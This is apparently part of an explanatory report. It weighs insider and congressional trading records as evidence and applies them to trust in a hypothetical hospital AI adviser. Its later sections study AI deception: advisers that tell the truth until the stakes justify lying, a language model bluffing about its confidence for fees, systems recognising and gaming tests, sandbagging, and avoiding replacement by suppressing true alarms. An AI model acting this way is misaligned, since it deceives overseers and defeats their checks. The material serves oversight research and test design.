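Contreras, Fidrmuc and Kozhan (2025), in *Insiders' information advantage*, dispute this explanation. They compared insiders with short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Short sellers are good at spotting when the market has misread public news, but they have no access to a company's secrets. If insiders were selling on secrets, their sales should be profitable even when short sellers disagreed. But in trades made shortly after earnings announcements between 2006 and 2017, insiders profited from selling only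 when short sellers were also betting against the stock. Some insider purchases did predict returns when short sellers were betting heavily against the stock, but these occurred in only about 2% of cases, where each case is one company in one quarter.

An outsider who already knows what short sellers are doing therefore learns little from an insider's sale. Similarly, if the hospital system's advantage lies in reading shared data well, a second competent analyst could reproduce much of it, and the system's alarm would add little to that analyst's opinion. The managers have no such substitute if the advantage comes from data nobody else has.

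Contreras and colleagues also found that, before the US tightened its rules in 2002, insiders' sales did predict price falls when short sellers disagreed, but that this predictive power dropped significantly afterwards. Most of the period that Cohen and colleagues studied came before the change, so part of their 0.82% may reflect behaviour that the law has since discouraged. An adviser's record can go out of date when the adviser's incentives change, even if the adviser knows as much as before.

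Purchases are more informative when several insiders buy at about the same time. *Do Insiders Cluster Trades with Colleagues?* (Alldredge and Blank, 2019) reports abnormal returns of more than 2% in the month after such purchases. If monthly abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 10%, this would raise the chance of beating the benchmark to about 58%. In Zhao's sample, purchases that followed another insider's purchase within 30 days earned 4.4% over 30 trading days, compared with 2.7% for the others. Cohen and colleagues found that returns rose with the number of opportunistic purchases but not with the number of routine ones.

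The number of buyers can mislead when they have a common reason to buy. In May 2026 the blogger Johnsen found that 28 officers of TSM had bought its shares within 20 days, which looked like an unusually strong signal. But 27 of the purchases took place on the same day at exactly $71.82, for between $1,900 and $11,500 each, almost certainly through a company share scheme. Counting the 28 purchases as independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, would have raised a 50% probability to over 97%. Even 28 officers buying on their own judgment would not justify that increase, because none of them could foresee the unrelated events that would also move the price. The calendar rule would not have flagged these purchases either, because it looks for habits over several years.

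### What is left after delay and costs

An outsider can't act until the filing appears, and by then other investors can read it too. Insiders filed 60% of the purchases in Zhao's sample after the market had closed. When the market opened the next morning, these stocks were already 1.96% higher on average. A portfolio that bought every stock at the closing price on the filing day earned an abnormal return of 2.14% a month, but outsiders couldn't have made most of those trades because the filings were not yet public. A portfolio that bought one trading day later earned 0.68% a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A follower who bought as soon as the market opened might do somewhat better.

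For individual purchases, the average abnormal return over 30 trading days was 3.6%. If the count starts a day later for purchases filed after the close, the average falls to 2.0% and the median falls from 1.3% to 0.2%. With this later start, barely more than half of the stocks beat their benchmark. Small companies' shares are also expensive to trade, and Zhao considers 3% a realistic cost for buying and selling, which would turn the 2.0% average return into a loss. Large investors would find these trades even harder to make, because a $50,000 order would exceed 5% of an average day's trading in more than half of the cases.

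These results are less favourable to followers than the earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues found that their results hardly changed if followers waited until the eleventh day of the next month to trade. But the companies they studied were larger on average and their data ended in 2007, so the two studies don't directly show that prices now adjust faster. Opportunistic purchases still did better than routine ones after Cohen and colleagues published their findings. From 2021 to 2024, opportunistic purchases in Zhao's sample gained 2.6% over 30 trading days, while routine ones lost 1.8%. But only 2% of purchases were routine, so excluding them would have added little to a follower's profits.

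Larger companies' shares are cheaper to trade, so followers might do better with them. Zhao tested this on insider purchases of at least $100,000 between March 2025 and June 2026, buying on the next trading day and selling 20 trading days later. Copying purchases made soon after another insider had bought produced a paper profit of about $739,000, 85% of it from a single quarter. The gain over similar stocks on the same dates was only about $60,000 at a trading cost of 0.25%, and under $6,000 at 0.5%. That comparison covered little more than half of the money invested, and its margin of error ran from a loss of over $500,000 to a gain of over $650,000, so it can't show whether followers had an advantage. Zhao also cites a 2025 study by Oenschläger and Möllenhoff, in which returns from following filings turned negative once the researchers limited each trade to an amount investors could realistically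 buy.

An outsider's profit from copying a trade is a poor measure of how much the trade reveals. Suppose an insider's purchase shows a company is worth 4% more than people thought, and the price rises by 4% before anyone else can buy. An outsider should now believe the company is worth more, but has nothing to gain by buying its shares. Similarly, the 0.82% may understate the information in the trades, because the portfolios started in the month after each trade and some prices had probably moved by then. The hospital doesn't have this problem, because if its system is right about the pipes, closing the unit protects the patients equally well no matter how many other people have heard the alarm.

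### Costly action and mere talk

An insider's purchase of shares is better evidence than a statement because the insider loses money if the price falls. Suppose chief executives call their shares undervalued in 90% of cases where this is true and 80% of cases where it is false. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If they buy shares with their own savings in 20% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, a purchase has a ratio of 4. Purchases are rarer than statements, but the risk of losing money deters most executives from buying when their shares aren't undervalued. Zhao notes that the contrast between purchases and sales fits this explanation, although other explanations predict it too.

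Insiders also report their purchases because the law requires it, not to send followers a message. An insider who wants to buy more shares would prefer that nobody copied them. But once they have finished buying, they benefit if followers push up the price. US law limits the temptation to exploit this by making insiders give up any profit from buying and selling the same company's shares within six months. The Federal Register rule does not extend that requirement to the directors and officers of foreign companies, so their purchases may deserve a little more suspicion.

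A purchase is a strong signal only if the insider has a lot to lose. The median purchase in Zhao's sample was $45,400, which a well-paid executive might risk just to reassure shareholders.

The hospital's system makes its recommendation to the managers and loses nothing if it is wrong, so its stated 95% is more like a chief executive praising the company than buying its shares. The managers therefore have less protection against careless or dishonest claims than an investor who follows insiders' trades, unless someone else has to pay for false alarms. A supplier that had to pay part of the cost of an unnecessary closure would have a reason to reduce false alarms, but it might then build a system that raised too few alarms.

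## What do outsiders gain by copying members of Congress?

Members of the US Congress may also know things about companies that outsiders don't. They often hear about new rules and government contracts before the public does, and they regularly meet executives and lobbyists. Like company insiders, they must by law disclose their trades but not their reasons. But the public may wait more than six weeks to learn of a member's trade, compared with two business days for an insider's.

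### The STOCK Act and the copiers

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 lets members of Congress trade stocks but makes clear that insider trading laws apply to them. They must disclose a trade within 30 days of receiving notice of it and within 45 days of making it, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a preliminary draft by Hutton, Shu and Song (2025), describes weaknesses in this disclosure rule, which covers only trades above $1,000. Officials often waive the usual $200 fine for a late report. In 2013 Congress dropped plans for a searchable database and let members continue to file on paper.

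Investors nevertheless use the filings to copy members' trades. Two exchange-traded funds, NANC and KRUZ, track members' portfolios (Roodman, Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning*). Phone apps report new filings, and some investors mimic the trades of Paul Pelosi, the husband of former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi (Ma, 2025, *Leaders in Congress outperform rank-and-file lawmakers on stock trades*).

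As of December 4, 2026, no ban on members' trading had become law. The House passed a bill in July, but it fell seven votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate in September. Democrats objected that Republicans had added a requirement for voters to show photo ID, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026). In early December House Republicans replaced a narrow bill, which some of their own members thought too weak, with one that would also cover the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. ABC News expected a vote the following week. Democrats promised to pass their own ban in January.

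The Republican bill would stop members from buying shares but let them sell if they gave at least seven days' public notice. Copiers would have no new purchases to follow, and among company insiders, purchases are more informative than sales. But copiers could act on a sale before the member did.

### Do members beat the market?

Two studies by Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues helped persuade the public that members of Congress are exceptional investors. The first (2004) tracked imaginary portfolios that held each stock for 12 months after a senator traded it. A strategy of buying what senators bought and betting against what they sold beat the market by 12% a year. The second (2011) found that stocks bought by House members beat the market by 6% a year.

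*Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) accepts these figures but disputes what they show. The 12% was the largest of eight estimates, at most three of which were statistically significant. It gave more weight to senators who traded more, and four senators made nearly half of the trades. With every senator counted equally, the advantage was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Stocks that House members sold went on to do as well as the ones they bought. Members may have favoured companies that happened to do well, but they showed no skill in choosing when to buy or sell.

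Eggers and Hainmueller then applied the same method to 48,309 trades from 2004 to 2008. The stocks members bought beat the ones they sold by 0.3% to 1.9% a year, depending on the calculation, but none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also reconstructed members' actual portfolios, which trailed an index fund by 2% to 3% a year. Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that few members trade on what they know, because a scandal could cost them their seats. If so, an outsider could be right that members have valuable information and still learn nothing from their trades.

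Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, reach a similar conclusion for 2012 to 2023, using the trades of all members and their immediate families. On average, members' portfolios matched the market at best. Their holdings followed professional analysts' recommendations, and the timing of their trades followed the mood of small investors on social media, so someone who already reads the analysts would learn little from the filings. Sacerdote had earlier told NPR that members' returns in a previous study were also average overall (Woods and Wong, 2024).

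Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, looked instead at party leaders, such as the speaker and the whips. They matched each leader to an ordinary member of similar age, sex, party, chamber and length of service. The future leaders did no better than their matches before promotion, but outperformed them by 47 percentage points a year afterwards. Only 20 leaders traded both before and after their promotion.

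| Study | Whose trades | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) | Senators | 1993–1998 | Stocks bought minus stocks sold, held 12 months | 12% a year above the market |
| Ziobrowski and colleagues (2011) | House members | Odd years, 1985–2001 | Stocks bought, held 12 months | 6% a year above the market |
| Eggers and Hainmueller | Both chambers | 2004–2008 | Same method, plus actual portfolios | No timing skill; portfolios 2–3% a year below the market |
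| Chen and Sacerdote | All members and immediate families | 2012–2023 | Portfolios compared with market benchmarks | Equal to the market or below it |
| Wei and Zhou | Leaders and matched members | 1995–2021 | Returns before and after promotion | Leaders 47 points a year ahead after promotion |

### How much to believe about the leaders

The details of the leaders' trades make luck a less likely explanation. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, Wei and Zhou's summary of their research, reports that leaders did much better when their party controlled their chamber. Companies whose shares they sold were more likely to face hearings or investigations in the following months. Their trades also predicted news that executives would have known in advance, such as dividend increases, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits. One would expect this pattern if leaders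 had received information from regulators and executives.

The size of the advantage is harder to believe. The 10% monthly spread assumed for company insiders' stocks is about 35% over a year. With that spread, if leaders' purchases beat the market by 47% a year, each would have a 91% chance of beating its benchmark over the year, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Company insiders' purchases, which earned a little over 6% a year in the study by Jeng and colleagues, would have a 57% chance. Leaders are unlikely to know that much more about companies than the people who run them. A few very large gains may have pulled up the average, especially with only 20 people. Dinerstein's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio* quotes a passage that gives the advantage as "up to" 47 points, so smaller estimates may be just as reasonable.

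Congress as a whole could have mediocre results even if its leaders had a 47-point advantage. Hutton and colleagues counted 318 members who disclosed at least one trade between 2013 and 2023. If ten of them were leaders with this advantage, they would raise the average return across all 318 by only 1.5 points a year, which is too small an effect to detect reliably. In Eggers and Hainmueller's study, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the average portfolio ran from 4.9% to 0.5% a year below the market.

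Eggers and Hainmueller found that members with leadership positions also trailed the market, which counts against a large advantage for leaders. But their group included committee leaders, and they measured whole portfolios, which consisted mostly of holdings bought in earlier years. New trades could have done well without changing the overall return much.

As with company insiders, outsiders can't copy a leader's trade until the filing appears, so even a well-informed trade can be worthless to them if the price has already moved. Some leaders' trades may still be worth copying at that point. Dinerstein reports that Wei and Zhou also tested portfolios that bought at disclosure, and that these beat expectations too. That is plausible if part of the leaders' advantage takes a long time to reach the share price, and companies whose shares they bought did win more federal contracts over the next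 one to two years.

### What a copier earns

*Trading on the Hill*, a study in the University of Gothenburg's online archive, tests copying the 5,225 purchases that House members disclosed from January 2020 to December 2024. It measures returns from the disclosure date. A portfolio that copied every purchase in equal amounts had an abnormal return of about −0.4% a month after trading costs, or nearly −5% a year.

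The archive lists no journal for the study, and the −0.4% is only marginally significant. By convention, this means chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of 0.8% or 0.9% a month to a gain of less than 0.1%. Copiers may have roughly broken even, but they are unlikely to have earned a worthwhile profit.

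If members' purchases contained no information, copiers would lose only their trading costs. But the study also found significantly negative abnormal returns in the 20 and 40 days after disclosure. Members may have been buying fashionable stocks that were already overpriced, which would fit Chen and Sacerdote's findings. Copiers may also have pushed prices too high. Hutton and colleagues cite research in which share prices rose when members disclosed purchases, and an unjustified rise would later reverse.

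The losses came mainly from copying Democrats. Republicans' purchases had abnormal returns close to zero, so an investor who copied only Republicans would have avoided the loss but gained nothing. Copying only leaders might work better if Wei and Zhou are right. An investor can identify leaders in advance, but would be relying on a few people, whose advantage might shrink once many others copied them.

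The figures that copying services publish can look much more favourable. The app Disclosed Capitol defines *Alpha* as a trade's return above the S&P 500 index, measured from the date of the trade. If a stock rose by 5% more than the index before the filing appeared, the app would count this as outperformance, although none of its users could have earned it. Roodman and colleagues, who try to predict which trades will do well, avoid this problem by giving their model each trade only on its filing date.

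Returns measured from the right date can still be misleading if someone chooses the examples after seeing how they performed. Disclosed Capitol's *Massive Gains Follow Disclosures of Tech Purchases by Three House Members* (2026) measures returns from disclosure, but it features three members because their purchases had already gained a great deal, so it can't show what a typical copier would have earned.

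Long winning streaks can mislead in the same way. If each of 318 members had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten of them would beat it five years in a row by luck alone. The LessWrong post *congressional insider trading* makes this argument about Nancy Pelosi, whose trades attract a lot of attention, and notes that her portfolio trailed the market in Eggers and Hainmueller's data for 2004 to 2008.

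### Trades that members disclose late or illegibly

Copiers see only the trades that members disclose, and members have some control over when and how they disclose them. Mike Garcia, a member of the House, sold Boeing shares weeks before his committee released a highly critical report about the company. Hutton and colleagues note that he disclosed the sale well after the 45-day deadline, and after he had won the 2020 election by 333 votes.

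They looked for the same behaviour in about 88,000 trades that members disclosed between 2013 and 2023. Each member's election season ran from a month before the primary to the general election in November. Trades disclosed in this season had abnormal returns 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than other trades, measured over the 30 to 60 days after the trade. The difference came mainly from members in close races, and retiring members showed no such pattern. Members also missed the disclosure deadline for 15.9% of trades in election season, compared with 11.5% at other times. This suggests that some members hold back their more profitable trades until voters are paying less attention.

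The form of the filing may also matter. From 2016 onwards, when most members filed electronically, trades reported on paper earned about 0.15 points more over 45 days than those reported electronically. *Unreadable Political Trades* examined 5,113 filings by House members from 2013 to 2022 and classed 1,581 of them as unreadable scans. It concludes that these filings help conceal profitable trades and trades in companies with political connections. Some members may file on paper just because they dislike the software, which wouldn't explain why their trades did better.

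These effects are small. Hutton and colleagues labelled members suspicious if they filed late unusually often or still used paper in 2017 or later. Over 45 days, the suspicious members' trades earned 0.3 points more than other members' trades. Under the same volatility assumptions as before, that raises the chance that a stock beats its benchmark from 50% to 51%. The gain also comes too early for copiers, who wait about six weeks on average for a filing and longer when it is late, so they may learn of the most informative trades last.

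The same problem could affect the hospital if its AI system, or the company that supplies it, decides which alarms and test results the managers see. A record of disclosed cases could look accurate because someone had delayed or left out the embarrassing ones. The managers should have the system automatically record every alarm as it occurs, in a form that neither the system nor its supplier can change.

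### What carries over to AI advice

Company insiders and members of Congress have access to information that outsiders lack. But an opportunistic insider's trade raised the chance of beating the benchmark to only about 53%, and the average member's trade doesn't seem to raise it at all. So the hospital's managers shouldn't assume an alarm is probably right just because the system reads every sensor in the building.

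Some signals can be useful even when the average is poor. Alarms that draw on several sensors might be much more reliable than the rest, just as leaders' trades may be better than other members'. But if the managers compare 20 kinds of alarm, one will probably look unusually accurate by chance. They should use past alarms to choose the promising kind, then test it on new ones before relying on it.

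The managers should be equally careful with a supplier's success stories. Suppose 200 hospitals use the system and each of its alarms has an even chance of being right. After five alarms at each hospital, the system will have a perfect record at about six of them. The supplier could truthfully describe those six in its brochure. The managers should ask for the results from all 200, or choose some hospitals at random and ask them directly.

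The benefit of following advice also depends on what the follower can still change. Suppose the system always detects contamination correctly, but only after the bacteria have infected most of the vulnerable patients. The managers should then believe the alarm, but closing the unit might prevent few infections. When deciding whether to act, they should count the infections that a closure could prevent after the alarm.

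Party leaders may also do well partly because they influence events. After they bought shares in a company, their party was more likely to vote for bills that helped the company. An AI system with control over the hospital's water heaters could affect whether its predictions came true. Its record would then be a poor guide to how well it detects problems it did not cause.

An AI system's alarm differs from a politician's trade in several ways, and some of them are reasons to trust the alarm more. The alarm doesn't have to predict a share price. The managers can also test their system on old cases and question it about its alarm, while investors who copy a senator's trades can't ask her why she made them. So the low likelihood ratios found in markets are no reason to expect equally low ones from AI.

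The hospital's position is worse in one respect, because its managers can never score a claim about what would have happened if they had kept the unit open. Researchers can eventually use later stock prices to score every trade that members disclose, including the ones nobody copied.

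## Can a track record earn trust for an adviser that may be strategic?

Most company insiders and politicians are not trying to mislead the people who copy their trades, but an AI adviser may know that its overseer is tracking its accuracy. If its aims differ from the overseer's, it can choose when to be accurate, and a long run of correct advice may mean only that it has not yet had enough to gain from lying.

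### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a decision-maker who depends on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend with the same aims or an enemy with opposite aims. Advisers cannot prove their motives, so they become credible only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do this too, until a decision is important enough that deceiving the decision-maker is worth losing the reputation.

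Imagine that the hospital's system advises on a small decision this week and a large one next month. Compared with ignoring the system, following correct advice saves the managers 1 unit of harm on the small decision and 20 on the large one. Following false advice costs them the same amounts. The system always knows the right answer, and the managers learn after each decision whether it told them the truth. They start out 90% sure that it is a friend. An enemy gains whatever the managers lose and loses whatever they gain:

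| What an enemy does | Small decision | Large decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies at once | +1 | 0 (the managers now ignore it) | +1 |
| Tells the truth, then lies | −1 | +20 | +19 |

An enemy does better by waiting until the large decision to lie. A friend would also tell the truth about the small decision, so correct advice there is equally likely from either, a likelihood ratio of 1. The managers should remain 90% sure that the adviser is a friend, which leaves a 10% chance that its advice on the large decision will be false.

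Ten correct answers on small decisions would not help either. An enemy would lose 10 units by giving them and still come out 10 ahead. Managers who assumed that an enemy lies half the time, whatever the stakes, would wrongly conclude from those ten answers that the system was 99.99% likely to be a friend.

Correct advice is informative when an enemy would have lied. In this example, an enemy waits to lie only if the later decision is more than twice as important as the earlier one. If the first decision were worth 11 units instead of 1, an enemy would lie about it, so correct advice would prove the system was a friend.

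A record can also raise trust that starts low, though not by much. If the managers were only 40% sure that the system was a friend, they would ignore its advice on the large decision, and an enemy that always told the truth about the small decision would gain nothing. In *equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, the enemy lies about the small decision a third of the time. Correct advice then raises the managers' credence from 40% to 50%, which makes them just willing to follow the system on the large decision.

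The managers can safely follow the advice on the small decision in the 90% case, because even an enemy system has a good reason to be right about it. Sobel uses this kind of reasoning to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, show that even an opportunistic firm can secure a high payoff by keeping its word to a long series of customers, if the customers are unsure which actions are open to it at any given time. Such a firm's record depends on what it stands to lose, and an enemy system no longer has a reputation to protect if the hospital announces that it will replace the system next month.

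A good record can still show that an adviser is competent. Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, consider a politician who doesn't know how able an adviser is, or whether the adviser favours an interest group. If biased and unbiased advisers both tell the truth for now, the politician learns about ability but not about bias. Suppose the hospital's system, when it reports what it believes, is right either 90% or 50% of the time, and the two are equally likely. Ten correct reports raise the chance that it is the more accurate kind from 50% to 99.7%, but don't change the chance that it is an enemy waiting for a larger decision.

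Pavesi and Scotti conclude that a decision-maker who cares enough about the future may prefer an adviser's bias to show early, even if that means receiving some bad advice. An overseer could apply this by giving an AI system chances to gain from a lie while the stakes are low. If a test offers a misaligned adviser nothing it wants, the overseer can't use the result to tell that adviser from an honest one.

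### When a lie looks like a mistake

In the hospital example, one lie exposes the enemy because the system always knows the right answer. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and market gurus who can profit by making misleading announcements about shares. Because these advisers' honest forecasts are sometimes wrong, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

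Suppose an honest system's reports are right 90% of the time. An opportunistic system has the same information but reports the opposite of what it believes in one case in ten, chosen at random, so its reports are right 82% of the time. If the managers initially think there is a 10% chance that their system is opportunistic, one wrong report raises this only to 17%, and seven correct reports in a row would bring it back below 10%. If the system is in fact opportunistic, the managers would typically need about 150 reports with verified results to go from 10% to 90%, and the system would have told about 15 lies by then.

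An opportunist would do more damage by saving its lies for the most important tenth of decisions. Its overall accuracy would still be 82%, but it would be right about those decisions only 10% of the time. If managers looked at those decisions separately, two false reports would raise their suspicion from 10% to 90%. An overseer should therefore break down an adviser's record by how much the adviser stood to gain. The managers would still have suffered two serious mistakes by the time their suspicion reached 90%.

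Benabou and Laroque suggest that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders when honesty is hard to verify. An insider who cannot trade has less reason to mislead the market. Similarly, the hospital could refuse to buy its system from a company that also sells water treatment.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee each time a user gives it a task. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user sees the result only if she hands over the task, so she learns nothing about the ability of an agent she turns down. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If users believed every agent was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, so a strategic agent could bluff without damaging its reputation.

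A language model then took the agent's place and was told its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks where it was likely to succeed, but also on 56% of those where it would probably fail. Its high confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 as evidence that it expected to succeed. When its own estimates implied that one report would pay more, it chose that report 95% of the time, so most of its bluffing was consistent with a calculation about fees and reputation. The role rewarded bluffing, and the 56% rate could be much lower for a model without that incentive.

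Arghal and colleagues calculate that this behaviour would eliminate 68% of what a trusting user could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss. The user could not recover the rest because the model gives the same report for many easy and hard tasks, and discounting those reports would not distinguish the easy tasks from the hard ones.

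### How being followed changes the signal

US insiders must disclose their trades, which gives them a reason to make those trades less revealing. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, model an insider who trades several times on the same private information and must report each trade afterwards. Trading on the information earns a profit now, but disclosing the trade lets other investors work out what the insider knows, which reduces later profits. The insider's best strategy is to add random noise to the trades, which Huddart and colleagues call *dissimulation*, so an insider with good news will sometimes sell.

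Suppose an insider who did not have to disclose trades would buy only on good news, so that a purchase would be conclusive evidence of it. If disclosure leads the insider to buy in 70% of cases with good news and 30% of cases with bad news, a purchase has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. This noise makes each trade harder to interpret, but in the model the public still learns more than it would without disclosure. The public benefits because share prices reflect the insider's information sooner and the insider earns less.

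Some insiders may deliberately trade against what they know. John and Narayanan (1997), in *Market Manipulation and the Role of Insider Trading Regulations*, show that mandatory disclosure can make this profitable. *Informed Manipulation* describes a similar incentive for informed traders more generally. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and an insider knows that good news will soon raise them to $110. The insider sells 100 shares, giving up a $1,000 gain. Followers read the filing and sell too, and the price falls to $96. The insider then buys 1,000 shares for $4,000 less than they would have cost at $100, and comes out $3,000 ahead. The US rule against profits from buying and selling within six months would take back only $400, because it would apply to just 100 of the shares.

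This trick works only if other traders follow insiders' trades and if it is rare. If insiders always sold before good news, followers would learn to buy when they saw a sale. But even the possibility of the trick makes a sale a weaker signal, because followers can't be sure it means bad news.

AI advice may change in a similar way once people rely on it. In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues asked a language model to answer multiple-choice mathematics questions and state its confidence in each answer. When they only asked for its confidence, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. When its confidence helped determine whether it earned a fee, only 74% of such answers were right. Its confidence was also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, because its average confidence was only 14 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, instead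 of 29. A hospital that measured its system's calibration before anyone acted on the alarms should therefore measure it again in normal use.

Pressure to keep a good reputation can also distort an honest adviser's recommendations. Pavesi and Scotti describe a patient who knows that some doctors profit from a certain treatment, and who will change doctors if this one recommends it. An unbiased doctor who wants to keep the patient may never recommend the treatment, even when the patient needs it. The hospital's managers could create the same problem by replacing any system that recommends closure. A system trained to avoid replacement might stop raising alarms, including true ones.

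### Starting small

A common way to build trust is to start with small decisions and raise the stakes gradually. *Credibility*, a course page based on Dixit and Nalebuff's book *Thinking Strategically*, lists moving in small steps as one of eight ways to build credibility and gives contracts with house builders as an example. A customer who pays in stages never has much to lose if the builder walks away.

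In the two-decision example, an enemy waited because the stakes rose from 1 to 20 in one step. Suppose the hospital instead raised the stakes by no more than 80% at a time, which would take six smaller decisions before the one worth 20. An enemy would then lose more by telling the truth than it could gain by waiting, so its best plan would be to lie about the first decision. The managers would identify it after losing 1 unit.

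A track record of good advice can earn trust only if giving that advice would set back a misaligned adviser's aims. A misaligned adviser to a hospital, for example, may want one particular outcome and not care how well the hospital handles its minor problems. It then loses nothing by advising truthfully on small decisions, and it will keep doing so until it can get the outcome it wants, however slowly the stakes rise.

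The risk of replacement can make waiting less attractive. If the hospital has a 20% chance of replacing the system before the next decision, an adviser that loses nothing by telling the truth will wait only if the stakes are about to rise by more than 25%. This may not hold for an AI system that expects its successor to have the same aims, because the successor could use the trust the system had built up.

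Raising the stakes gradually limits how much an enemy can gain from its first lie, even if it doesn't expose the enemy. It also gives the managers time to discover ordinary incompetence. But some decisions have no smaller version. If the hospital's largest decision is whether to evacuate the whole building, the stakes will still rise sharply at that point, however well the adviser has done on water filters and single wards.

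### Tests the adviser cannot recognise

Overseers often check an AI system's answers against facts they already know, but a misaligned system can pass such checks and still mislead. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, give the example of a treatment that 40% of patients need. An AI system receives new data that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does, but the system reports that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. Doctors who believed the report would treat only patients who don't need it. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the system's advice can affect.

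An overseer can do better with tests that look exactly like real decisions. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI system that takes a series of tests before an overseer decides whether to deploy it on a real task. The system chooses a good or a bad action in each test and in the real task. An aligned system prefers the good action. A misaligned one gains R if it takes the bad action in the real task, loses 1 if it takes the good action in the real task, and gets nothing if the overseer doesn't deploy it.

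If a misaligned system can recognise the tests, it will pass them all and then misbehave, so the tests are worthless. Now suppose the overseer resets its memory after each test and makes the tests indistinguishable from the real task. The system can't save its bad behaviour for the right moment, because it never knows when that is. It has to use the same probability p of acting well each time. If the overseer deploys only systems that act well in all N tests, a misaligned system expects to gain

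p^N × [(1 − p)R − p]

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is its average payoff from the real task. If it never acts well, it will never reach the real task. If it always acts well, it will reach the real task but do the opposite of what it wants. Its best choice lies in between:

p = [N / (N + 1)] × [R / (R + 1)]

Suppose R is 9 and the overseer starts with a 10% credence that the system is misaligned:

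| Hidden tests | Chance that a misaligned system acts well each time | Chance that it passes them all | Credence that a system is misaligned after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A misaligned system that passes ten tests will also behave well in the real task 82% of the time, because it still doesn't know that the task is real. Chen and colleagues call this the disciplining effect, and they call the removal of misaligned systems the screening effect. Misaligned systems that would rather behave well than not be used at all are easier to handle, because they will always behave well as long as they can't tell which tasks are real.

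The table assumes that an aligned system never makes a mistake. If it acted badly by accident 1% of the time, it would fail at least one of 50 tests in 39% of cases. An overseer who didn't want to reject so many aligned systems would have to tolerate a few failures, which would let misaligned systems misbehave more often without being rejected.

Memory matters because it can let a system work out when testing has ended. Chen and colleagues also consider a system that remembers its past tests but doesn't know how many there will be. If the overseer can commit in advance to a random number of tests, this works almost as well. But the overseer must then sometimes deploy a system after little or no testing. An overseer who can't commit to that will keep testing, and a misaligned system will behave well until the last possible test is over. Passing the tests then doesn't change the overseer's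 credence, as in the example of the friend and the enemy.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that humans cannot verifiably forget, but secure hardware can run a program and then enforce the deletion of what it processed. The hospital could restore its system to the same saved state before every case and mix live sensor readings with old readings from buildings where a laboratory had cultured the water.

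Making tests look real is harder. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that safety testing relies on AI agents being unable to tell a simulation from the real world. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated 43% of its audit transcripts as tests shows that this assumption can be unreliable. However, Chen and colleagues prove that screening can still work with enough tests, provided that every clue the system might see in the real task also appears in some of the tests. A system that often suspects a test is therefore less of a problem than one that can be certain when a task is real. If only one test in 20 is fully convincing, the overseer may need roughly 20 times as many tests.

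Hidden tests can also help with advice that nobody can check, if the system can't tell it apart from advice that somebody can check. A misaligned system would then have to treat both the same way. The hospital could ask about a set of pipes without revealing whether a laboratory already knows the answer. But if it asked how many patients would die if the unit stayed open, it could not easily hide that nobody can look up the answer.

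### Evidence that human advisers cannot give

The hospital can ask hundreds of copies of its AI system the same question and change one detail at a time, which wouldn't work with a human adviser, who would remember the earlier answers. For example, the hospital could give 400 copies identical sensor readings and tell half of them that the supplier earns a fee from every closure. If 12% of the copies told about the fee recommended closure, compared with 4% of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The managers would then have evidence that the fee affected the advice, but they still wouldn't know whether any of the pipes were contaminated.

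Repeated trials can uncover rare lies. If a system lies in one case in 1,000, 3,000 trials on independent cases have a 95% chance of including at least one lie, although the managers need to know the correct answers to recognise it. But if the system lies only in a situation that nobody thinks to include, more trials will not help. Copies of a system share the same aims, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is honest.

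Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what an overseer can learn when an AI system may hide both its aims and its abilities. A weak system can't pass tests that are beyond it, so good results prove ability. A system that does badly may still be capable, because it can fail tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In their model, if more capable systems are also less biased, an overseer can grant more freedom to those that do well and lose nothing by not knowing their aims. If more capable systems are more biased, tests can't help the overseer decide how much freedom to allow, and the best it can do is set the same limits for all systems.

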